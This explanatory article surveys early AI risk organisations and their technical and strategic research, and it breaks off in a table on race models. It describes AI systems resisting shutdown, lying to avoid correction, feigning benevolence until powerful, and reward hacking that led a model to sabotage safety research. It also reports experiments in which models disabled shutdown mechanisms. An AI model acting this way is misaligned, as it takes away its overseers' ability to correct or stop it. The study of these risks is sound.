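# Early AI risk research organisations and their influence on mainstream AI policy

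## Who were the first AI risk research organisations, and what did they fear?

AI risk research organisations study how artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and how people might prevent one. The earliest were small nonprofits and university institutes that opened in the United States and Britain between 2000 and 2014. Their concerns about AI centred on two technologies that did not yet exist: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual tasks that a human can, and superintelligence, which would substantially exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. They argued that a superintelligence could escape human control and kill everyone. This would make it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

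Work on AI risk is divided into alignment and AI governance. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend. AI governance is the study and practice of the laws, institutions and agreements that steer AI development.

The fear is older than the organisations. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that as machines grew more efficient, the catastrophe of "the dominance of the machine" came nearer. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces today's talk of existential risk to this warning. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when such machines arrive, and listed the "physical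 extinction of the human race" among the possible results. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, classes all of this as speculation, though its influence lasted. None of the three founded an organisation to work on the problem.

### The organisations

The first AI risk research organisation was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, started it with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who supplied the money. *Timeline of AI safety*, a chronology of the field, dates the founding to 27 July 2000. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) admitted that the institute was still "too small to carry out all the needed research", and a year later its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley, California. In December 2012 it sold its name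 and its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the next month it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005. It studied humanity's long-term prospects, with AI as one threat among several, and closed in 2024. The risk researchers Seth Baum and Tony Barrett set up the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States in 2011. This small think tank also studies AI alongside other dangers, such as nuclear war.

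The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, although the *Timeline* dates its launch to 2013. Rees's involvement is a little surprising, because in *Our Final Century* (2003) he had put Vinge at the edge of "the visionary fringe", as Burden notes, and had compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture.

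Tallinn also helped start the Future of Life Institute in March 2014, together with the cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre and the researchers Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Its stated mission is to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from large-scale risks, and it does so mainly through grants, conferences and advocacy. In 2021, a gift of cryptocurrency brought its endowment to about $665 million, making it the only one of these organisations to become rich.

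This was a small circle, and the same names recur in accounts of it. The *Timeline* lists Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel as key funders of the early groups. From about 2013 the groups drew closer to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. The movement became a main source of money and staff for AI risk work.

### How the Singularity Institute reversed its aim

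The original goal of Yudkowsky and the Atkinses, according to MIRI, was "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". In 2008 blog posts, Yudkowsky recalled having reasoned that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover morality and follow it. A superintelligence, he had thought, would therefore turn out good without special effort, and the sooner it existed the better. But if intelligence does not bring good values with it, the designers have to supply them, and a project that hurries will finish before anyone knows how.

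Nobody has established exactly when the change happened, probably because it came in stages. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky already asked whether a mind beyond human level would be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring", and set out to design a benevolent one. He called it Friendly AI, the early name for AI whose goals are reliably good for humans. MIRI dates the realisation that there was a problem to between 2000 and 2003. But according to the *Timeline*, the institute stated on its tax forms until 2006 that its purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Burden also finds the timing unclear, and adds that Yudkowsky considers most of his own work from before 2002 obsolete.

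### The argument for extinction risk

These groups came to share an argument based on a few texts: Bostrom's papers of 2003 and 2012, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's paper "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008). Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* later brought it to a wide audience. The argument has four steps, and critics have attacked all of them.

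The argument begins with Good's intelligence explosion. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outperformed people at all intellectual tasks could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. If an AI took a year to double its own research speed, the next doubling would take six months and the one after that three, and the entire endless series would fit inside two years. But this acceleration depends on how hard the improvements are to find. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the extra work cancels out the extra speed and every doubling takes a full year.

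Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged both pressures but thought the fast outcome more likely. They reasoned that by the time someone wrote the right software, there might be enough cheap hardware to run many copies of it at high speed. They also saw no reason to think human intelligence was near the upper limit, since humans are "the first and possibly dumbest species capable of producing a technological civilization". In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom thought AI might go from human-level to superintelligent in days. The institute's case for a fast outcome also relied partly on its suspicion that AI needed new insight rather than faster computers. That guess has held up poorly, and Burden credits massive increases in computation with part of the success of neural networks after 2012.

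In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that great intelligence need not come with good will. The young Yudkowsky had assumed that it always did, in which case great intelligence would be no threat. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. A brilliant AI could, for example, aim only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

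Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on any other day. The man may well be irrational, but he could still plan very well. So even if there are moral truths that every fully rational being would obey, a machine could be extremely capable without being fully rational in that sense. Bostrom's thesis is that a highly intelligent machine could have a goal such as counting grains of sand, which doesn't mean that engineers will build one. But he did think a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be easier to build in than human values.

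Yudkowsky's chapter made a related point against careless forecasts, including hopeful ones. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but that does not mean the future will be full of them, because the forecaster has not asked whether it would have a motive to bake them. The passage was popular enough to get its own page, *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy*, on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts.

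Omohundro's work supplied the reason for thinking that even a machine with a harmless-sounding goal, such as counting sand, could be dangerous. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk from the previous year, Omohundro (2009) reasoned that a robot built only to play chess can play no more games once someone turns it off. Being off is therefore close to the worst result by the robot's own measure, and a capable enough robot would act to prevent it. It would also have reason to copy itself onto other machines and take their resources.

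The logic comes from economics, where a utility function assigns a number to every outcome and a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If the robot scores one point per game and has 10,000 games ahead of it, accepting shutdown has an expected utility of zero, and resisting with a one-in-ten chance of success has an expected utility of 1,000. The robot therefore resists, even if no programmer gave it a fear of death.

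Omohundro argued that we should expect an AI to behave like this textbook agent because other agents can exploit anything less consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. An AI able to rewrite itself would have an incentive to remove such flaws. Burden is more doubtful. People are the most generally intelligent beings known, and they do not obviously maximise any utility function, so it is unclear whether a superintelligence would.

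Bostrom turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain subgoals because these raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He discussed five: survival, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming more intelligent, better technology, and more resources. As an example of the second, Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed. An AI with a bad goal would have the same reason to protect it. Even an AI with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there were 32, as long as it had no better use for them.

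Bostrom attached conditions that people can easily leave out when they retell the argument. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of others. Expansion might not be worthwhile for an agent that faced equally powerful rivals or lacked cheap technology. The core idea is still simple. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that a nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it, while adults at some lectures had stood up, red in the face, to object.

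The remaining step in the argument is that designers cannot simply give the machine the right goal, because nobody knows how to write down what people value. If designers could, the rest of the argument would matter much less. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested that machines could learn to recognise human happiness from cues such as smiling faces, and to want more of it. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile, and end up filling the galaxy with molecular ones. In his *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of being "more concerned with dramatic effect than with truth", and of confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework for training by reward, with one particular kind of neural network.

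An accurate list of today's values would not solve the problem either. Yudkowsky and colleagues observed that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to re-establish slavery. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes agreed. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. Burden describes it as more a design philosophy than a blueprint, and says it left open questions such as how much agreement would be enough.

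Bostrom's best-known example combines the four steps. In the 2003 paper, he imagines that well-meaning programmers mistakenly produce a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It resists every attempt to alter that goal and converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The machine bears people no malice, but it uses the energy and materials they need to live. Yudkowsky and colleagues added that the fault might be hard to catch early. An unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, since being destroyed would end its work, so good behaviour in a test would be weak evidence of good goals.

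### What they asked for, and five levels of policy uptake

In the early years, the researchers who made this argument did not demand a ban. Bostrom ended the 2003 paper in favour of building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect humanity from other existential risks, such as war with advanced nanotechnology. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues doubted that a restrictive global treaty would work, because the benefits of AI and the advantage it would give over competitors would make the treaty hard to enforce.

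They asked for research instead. Part of it was mathematical work on how an ideal reasoner should reason, decide and trust its successors, which MIRI came to call agent foundations. They also wanted work on international cooperation, because they feared an arms race that the least careful competitor might win. The pressure on competing developers or states to be less cautious so they don't fall behind is usually called race dynamics. MIRI concluded only much later that stopping was the one reasonable response. It now proposes a binding international agreement to halt the development of more capable general AI.

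A government can grant one of these requests and ignore another, and it can praise an idea for years without acting on it. Policy uptake, or how far a government has adopted an idea, therefore has five levels. For example, a government might adopt, to some degree, the idea that companies should test powerful AI for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

1. The government mentions the idea. A minister raises it in a speech, or officials describe it in a report.
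2. It builds an institution, such as a public office with staff who can carry out the tests.
3. It asks for voluntary action. Companies promise to test, and pay no penalty if they break the promise.
4. It imposes a binding duty. A law requires the tests and punishes companies that skip them.
5. It restricts development, for example by forbidding a company to train a more powerful model at all. A halt would be the extreme case.

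At the upper levels, a law has to define whom it covers. It usually targets frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Legislators can identify these models with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the law covers a model.

The scale measures what a government did, but not who persuaded it. A parliament may pass a law that matches an old proposal from Oxford or Berkeley even if no member has heard of the proposal, so a claim of influence also needs evidence of how the idea reached the government.

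## What did their technical research try to solve, and what did it produce?

For about fifteen years, MIRI's researchers kept returning to the difficulty of correcting a mistake in a capable machine's goals if the machine protects whatever goals it has. They wanted a machine that would accept correction and keep accepting it after rewriting its own code. Yudkowsky did nearly all of the early work, which was informal design. From about 2013, the institute concentrated on mathematics.

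### Friendly AI designs

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with an AI that has three goals, one of which its programmers want to delete. The AI predicts that its future self will work towards all three goals if it refuses, but only two if it agrees. It refuses because that better serves the goals it has now.

Yudkowsky proposed making the AI unsure of its goals. It would treat them as guesses about what friendly behaviour is, and treat the programmers' remarks as evidence. He called this external reference semantics. In his example, an action is friendly in 90,000 of 100,000 possible worlds. In just nine of those 90,000, the programmer types that the action is unfriendly. If the programmer also objected in, say, 9,000 of the other 10,000 worlds, an objection would leave nine chances in 9,009 that the action was friendly, and the AI's confidence would drop from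 90% to about 0.1%. An AI that reasoned this way would have a reason to seek objections, because they would help it find out what it was supposed to do.

Yudkowsky warned that unless the design was very careful, the AI's real goal would turn out to be whatever signal adjusted the probabilities, such as the typed approval itself. He also wrote a comic dialogue in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it starts turning the universe into copies of the programmer. An improved version accepts the correction politely but has already transformed the American Midwest while they were talking, and only the last version asks before acting.

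*Creating Friendly AI* was a design document of nearly 300 pages. In July 2001, the institute began developing Flare, a programming language for AI. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute cancelled the project in 2003.

The design also left open what "friendly" should mean. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed defining it by what people would want if they were better informed, rather than by what they say they want. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him. He would agree at once if somebody explained, so it is safe to guess that he wants box B. It is riskier to act on a wish that he would accept only after years of education, and riskier still to act on one that he could never understand.

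Yudkowsky rejected a simple majority vote as a way to combine different people's wishes. A strong and settled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%. He also made it easier for the combined wishes to forbid an action than to require one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to work out, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down.

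The procedure was meant to run first, work out what humanity wanted in its place, and then replace itself with that, which might not be an AI at all. Yudkowsky intended this to protect against programmers choosing the wrong moral principles. But his essay describes the step that turns facts about a person's brain into that person's considered wishes only as "something complicated". He declared parts of the essay obsolete two days after writing it.

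In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) considered the theory an improvement on the institute's earlier guidelines, which relied on words such as "valid" and "good" without defining them. He objected that it still discounted the politics that would come before the singularity. The objection has some force, because Yudkowsky's plan assumed that a well-meaning team would raise the money, solve the technical problems and finish before anybody else, and his essay has little to offer if another team finishes first.

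### Can an agent trust its successor?

Yudkowsky did not think choosing the AI's goals was the hardest part. The AI would also have to keep its goals intact while it rewrote itself. In 2004 he described this problem as "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", but it proved difficult.

MIRI later called the subject Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge. An agent cannot predict every move of a smarter successor, just as an average chess player who writes a champion chess program cannot predict every move it makes. The programmer can still have good reason to expect the program to win. MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes the task as ensuring that an agent reasons reliably about its own future versions.

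In 2013 Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff studied an agent that takes an action only if it can prove that the action will achieve its goal. Call the axioms it reasons from T. The agent is considering whether to build a successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. It reasons as follows:

1. Whatever the successor does, it will first have proved from T that the action achieves the goal.
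2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

The agent cannot prove the second line. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem about any consistent set of axioms T strong enough for ordinary arithmetic: if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P. If T could prove that its own proofs are always trustworthy, it could prove in particular that "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent. The agent therefore has no proof that a successor exactly as good as itself is safe to build. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

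The agent can get around this by building a successor that uses a weaker set of axioms, one that T can prove is trustworthy. But that successor can only approve a successor with even weaker axioms, so a machine that was supposed to improve itself a thousand times would lose some of its reasoning power each time.

People trust each other's arithmetic without proving that arithmetic is sound, so the obstacle may not matter for real machines, which reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, which made it narrower than it first looked. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties in their successors. Positive results of that kind took another twelve years, and *Understanding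 Trust* sketches some basic ones for agents that maximise expected utility.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

A stable goal is an advantage only if it is the right one. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong asked how to build an AI that would help its programmers fix it. A corrigible AI tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and makes sure any new AI it builds is corrigible too.

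The paper argues against relying on the kind of uncertainty Yudkowsky proposed in 2001. Suppose an AI must maximise people's inner satisfaction but does not know what satisfies them. Its programmers assume they can complain if something goes wrong. The AI would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it is uncertain only about what satisfies people and not about whether satisfaction is the right thing to maximise.

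Penalties for deception would not be enough either, because the AI would have an incentive to find ways of misleading people that the definition of deception did not cover. The researchers compared this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted an AI that had no incentive to resist in the first place.

They studied the simplest form of correction, a button that shuts the AI down. The AI's utility function should meet five conditions:

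1. The AI shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds successors and subsystems only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal work as well as it can.

A numerical example shows why the second and third conditions conflict. Suppose the AI expects 100 points from its normal work, and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The AI can cut that chance to 10% by lying, which means giving up 10 points' worth of work. If shutdown earns nothing, honesty has an expected value of 50 points and lying has an expected value of 0.9 × 90 = 81, so the AI lies. If shutdown earns 200 points, the AI would prefer the programmers to press the button, and might do something alarming to persuade them. The AI gains nothing by interfering only if shutdown earns about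 100 points, the same as normal work.

But the value of normal work changes. An AI that wins the lottery suddenly has more to lose from shutdown. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested a remedy, starting from the image of someone sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The designers should make the AI indifferent to whether this happens. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, N is the AI's score for normal work, S is its score for shutting down properly, and *a* is the action it takes before anyone decides about the button. If nobody presses the button, the AI receives N. If somebody does, it receives S plus a correction:

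f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

E means expected value. The correction raises the shutdown score to equal, on average, the score the AI would have received by carrying on. The paper proved that this AI shuts down when told to, and that it will not give up any normal work to make a button press more or less likely.

Unfortunately, they also proved that until the button is either pressed or left alone, the AI acts exactly as if it were certain that nobody will press it. This causes two problems. Suppose the AI is writing software for the heavy machinery on a building site. Because it plans as though shutdown commands will never come, it will not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey them. The correction also makes up for the points the AI would lose when the machinery failed to stop.

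The other problem is that the correction can give the AI a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose the AI will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, which is worth 10 points, and the correction would give the AI the same 10 points after tails, so it builds the arm. In a more serious case, an AI that could not reach its button might commit itself to doing damage after bad news, so that humans would shut it down.

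According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's version avoids the problem with the machinery but still leads the AI to act as if it had false beliefs, and so to take bad gambles. They concluded that nobody had a solution. They used the button as a simple model of correction in general and did not expect engineers to fit one to real machines. The best available method failed the fourth condition completely in this model.

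### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, took a different approach to the problem in a paper she presented in 2016, which describes an AI that optimises less strongly for a high score. An AI that optimises for the highest possible score will search for extreme plans, which are the most likely to exploit a mistake in the scoring. For example, an AI whose job is to make money on the stock market would ignore whether its plan also caused a crash.

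The designers begin with a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The AI ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best-scoring fraction, q, and picks one of those at random, with the same relative probabilities as before. Taylor called this kind of AI a quantilizer. If q is 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it behaves more and more like a maximiser.

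Because the AI discards every action outside the top fraction q, each remaining action becomes 1/q times as likely as it was. So for any measure of harm that is never negative, including harms the designers forgot about, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

Suppose one in a million of the plans a person might choose would cause a disaster costing $1 billion. The expected cost of imitating the person is $1,000. At q = 0.01, the AI picks at random from the best-scoring 1% of plans. In the worst case, all the disastrous plans are in that 1%, so the chance of picking one rises to one in 10,000 and the expected cost rises 100-fold to $100,000. A maximiser that ranked a disastrous plan first would choose it every time, at a cost of $1 billion. *When to use quantilization* explains that no other method achieves a higher expected utility without making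 some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under imitation.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If people choose disastrous plans fairly often, limiting the AI to 100 times that risk offers no reassurance. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. If the AI makes a fresh choice at every step with q = 0.01, a bad sequence of two choices can become 10,000 times as likely, and a bad sequence of three can become a million times as likely.

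The successor problem recurred with quantilizers. MIRI argued that a quantilizer might avoid handing its work over to a maximiser, as long as such a step was very unlikely under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in agent foundations, is less hopeful. It observes that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds another agent.

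Quantilizers were among the few MIRI ideas to get an experimental test, though a small one. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) simulated agents moving around a grid with one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 points each. A faulty tile displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. A standard learning agent spent almost all its time on the faulty tile. After a million steps, a quantilizing agent had collected about as much displayed reward as the standard agent, and much more real reward. However, its best setting depended on the number of goal tiles, which designers would not know in an unfamiliar world.

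### Logical induction

MIRI's most admired result is about uncertainty in mathematics. An agent assessing a successor has to form beliefs about computations it has no time to run. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, this follows from arithmetic, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not done the calculation should give it a probability of about 10%. I. J. Good, who later proposed the intelligence explosion, had recognised the problem by 1950.

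Garrabrant and colleagues treated beliefs as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives the statement a probability of 30% must buy or sell the share at 30 cents. Every day a slow theorem-prover outputs some new proofs, and the reasoner updates its prices.

A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient if a computer can work out its strategy in polynomial time, so the computation does not grow exponentially from one day to the next. It exploits the reasoner if it makes unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited loss. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the central theorem that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem-prover.

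Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for larger and larger *n*. A trader could sell one share of each claim. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, the trader would pay out about 10 cents per share on average and keep 20, so its total profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor cannot let this go on for ever, so its price has to settle near 10 cents. The trader can profit just by noticing the pattern, without knowing any digit in advance.

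"Logical Induction" builds such a reasoner by combining all possible efficient traders into one, limiting how much each can lose, and setting prices every day at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. As a result, the reasoner's beliefs become consistent in the limit, and it often recognises patterns long before anyone proves them. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones without running into the usual paradoxes of self-reference. This is a modest form of the trust that Löb's theorem rules out for agents that require proof.

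This work did not produce a usable system. The algorithm wastes enormous amounts of computation, does not make decisions, and has guarantees that apply only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, asked its technical advisers and a group of outside academics to read a selection of MIRI's papers to help it judge whether such work was worth funding. It published its conclusions in September 2016, the same month *Logical Induction* appeared.

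Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI had made limited progress on its agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might support. It likened the work it reviewed to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years.

MIRI believed that nobody could make a superintelligence safe without first understanding what good reasoning is, even for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power. Many sceptics of this approach expected advanced AI to grow out of existing machine learning, and doubted that researchers could learn much about it from theorems about ideal reasoners.

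Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway. It credited the institute with drawing attention to the problem early, and saw some value in an approach so different from everyone else's. In 2017 it gave a further $3.75 million, which the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists as MIRI's largest single grant up to then. By then a machine-learning researcher with a strong reputation had reviewed *Logical Induction* very favourably, but Open Philanthropy's advisers were on balance still sceptical. The grants are therefore weak evidence that experts had come to support MIRI's agenda, because Open Philanthropy was betting on a small chance of a large benefit.

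### Secrecy, and a verdict of failure

MIRI also began to change course in 2017, when it started a line of research that needed engineers as well as mathematicians. Edward Kmett, a programmer well known for his work in the language Haskell, joined the following year. In November 2018, Nate Soares, the executive director, explained that MIRI wanted new foundations for AI, different from the training methods behind modern neural networks, so that people could understand and direct the resulting systems from the start.

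Soares gave few details because MIRI had decided to keep its results internal unless someone made a case for releasing them. One reason was that an insight into how minds work might help others build AGI sooner. Soares also believed that researchers would think more freely if they did not have to worry whether each idea was safe to share.

The policy followed from MIRI's beliefs about the danger, but it prevented outside experts, who had judged the earlier work harshly, from evaluating the new work. MIRI did continue to publish some of its older kind of research, including *Embedded Agency*.

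In December 2020, Soares reported that the new push had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI had received a record $7.7 million grant from Open Philanthropy earlier that year, so a lack of money is an unlikely explanation. Most of the results remain unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether the idea was unsound or just too difficult for a small team. The institute looked for another plan, and later moved from research towards advocacy.

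### What survived

MIRI's lasting technical legacy is more a set of problems and the terms people use to discuss them than methods such as logical inductors or utility indifference, which AI companies do not use to train language models. MIRI shares the credit for those problems and terms with other traditions.

One of the most influential of these problems came from outside the secret programme. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) started from the fact that engineers run a training process that searches for a neural network with a good score, rather than writing the network's behaviour by hand. The resulting network may itself work by searching for ways to reach a goal, and this goal need not match the score. Similarly, evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans invented contraception. A network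 that understood its situation might also behave well during training to prevent training from changing its goal. Yudkowsky and colleagues had already warned in 2010 that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence, and the 2019 paper explained how ordinary machine learning could produce such an AI by accident.

Evan Hubinger later moved to the AI company Anthropic and helped test related ideas on language models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do things that nobody had trained it to do, such as faking good behaviour and trying to sabotage safety research. This is good evidence that training can teach more than its designers intend, but it does not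 show that the model contained the inner search for a goal that the 2019 paper had described.

Research on the shutdown problem has also moved from theorems to experiments. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models simple tasks in a computer environment that included a shutdown mechanism. Several leading models sometimes disabled the mechanism to finish the task, even when told not to interfere with it, and in some conditions they did so in up to 97% of runs. Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown for much the same reason, but these models had no explicit utility function like the one in the 2015 paper. They may have learned from training that finishing the task matters more than following every instruction.

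Philosophers have also taken up the problem. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) proposes an AI whose final goal is to be shut down. If such an AI found a way to escape human control, it would switch itself off instead of doing harm. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an AI would manipulate people into pressing its shutdown button. Goldstein argues that this risk is not so serious, partly because the designers could give the AI access to the button.

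Research on programming languages has raised a question similar to the old one about successors. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying software should have to supply a proof with each change, so that people can still be sure of the system's properties. This is close to what MIRI wanted in 2013, but Amin returns to the idea because of progress in software verification and in language models.

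With reward problems, the debt to other fields is larger still. The basic idea is Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Language-model developers met it in reward models, which are networks that learn to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when a system pursues the predicted preference too hard. One of the methods it studied was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. The true score then roughly follows the formula

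R = d(α − βd)

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original behaviour, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The score rises until *d* = α/(2β) and then falls.

Like Taylor's quantilizer, best-of-n sampling limits how much more likely any answer can become. Keeping the best of 100 answers makes any given answer at most 100 times as likely as before, the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. But the technique comes from machine-learning practice, and developers did not need Taylor's theorem to use it.

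It also shares the quantilizer's weakness. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the exact effects of optimisation in a toy case with five possible outputs. Before any optimisation, the average true reward is about 0.31. As one faulty measure guides the system more strongly, the true reward rises to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. A method that limits how far the outputs can shift does better, finishing at 0.60. With a different faulty measure, though, the same method lowers the true reward to 0.04 while the measured reward rises to 0.87. The limit gave no protection in that case because the bad output was already close to the system's normal behaviour.

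## What did their strategic research say about races, secrecy and government?

A complete solution to the shutdown problem would be useless if the first team to build advanced AI did not use it. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, sometimes with colleagues from MIRI, therefore studied future developers and the pressures on them. Most of this work was philosophy and simple mathematics, and it rarely mentioned particular laws. Around 2018, a new group at Oxford started to turn it into questions that governments could see as their responsibility.

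### A race to be first

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. Shulman contributed to it as a research fellow at MIRI. The race has four steps:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first and wins.
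4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with no enmity does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. Suppose there are two teams, µ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. At equilibrium both choose a safety level of 0.5, which makes the chance of disaster 50%. A team that cut its safety level by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so it would gain 0.005. But it would also lose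 0.005, because the risk of disaster would rise by 0.01 in the half of cases where it was going to win anyway. Neither team therefore benefits from changing its safety level. In general, when no team knows any team's capability, the equilibrium safety level for *n* teams is µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners and the race is safer. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

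| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
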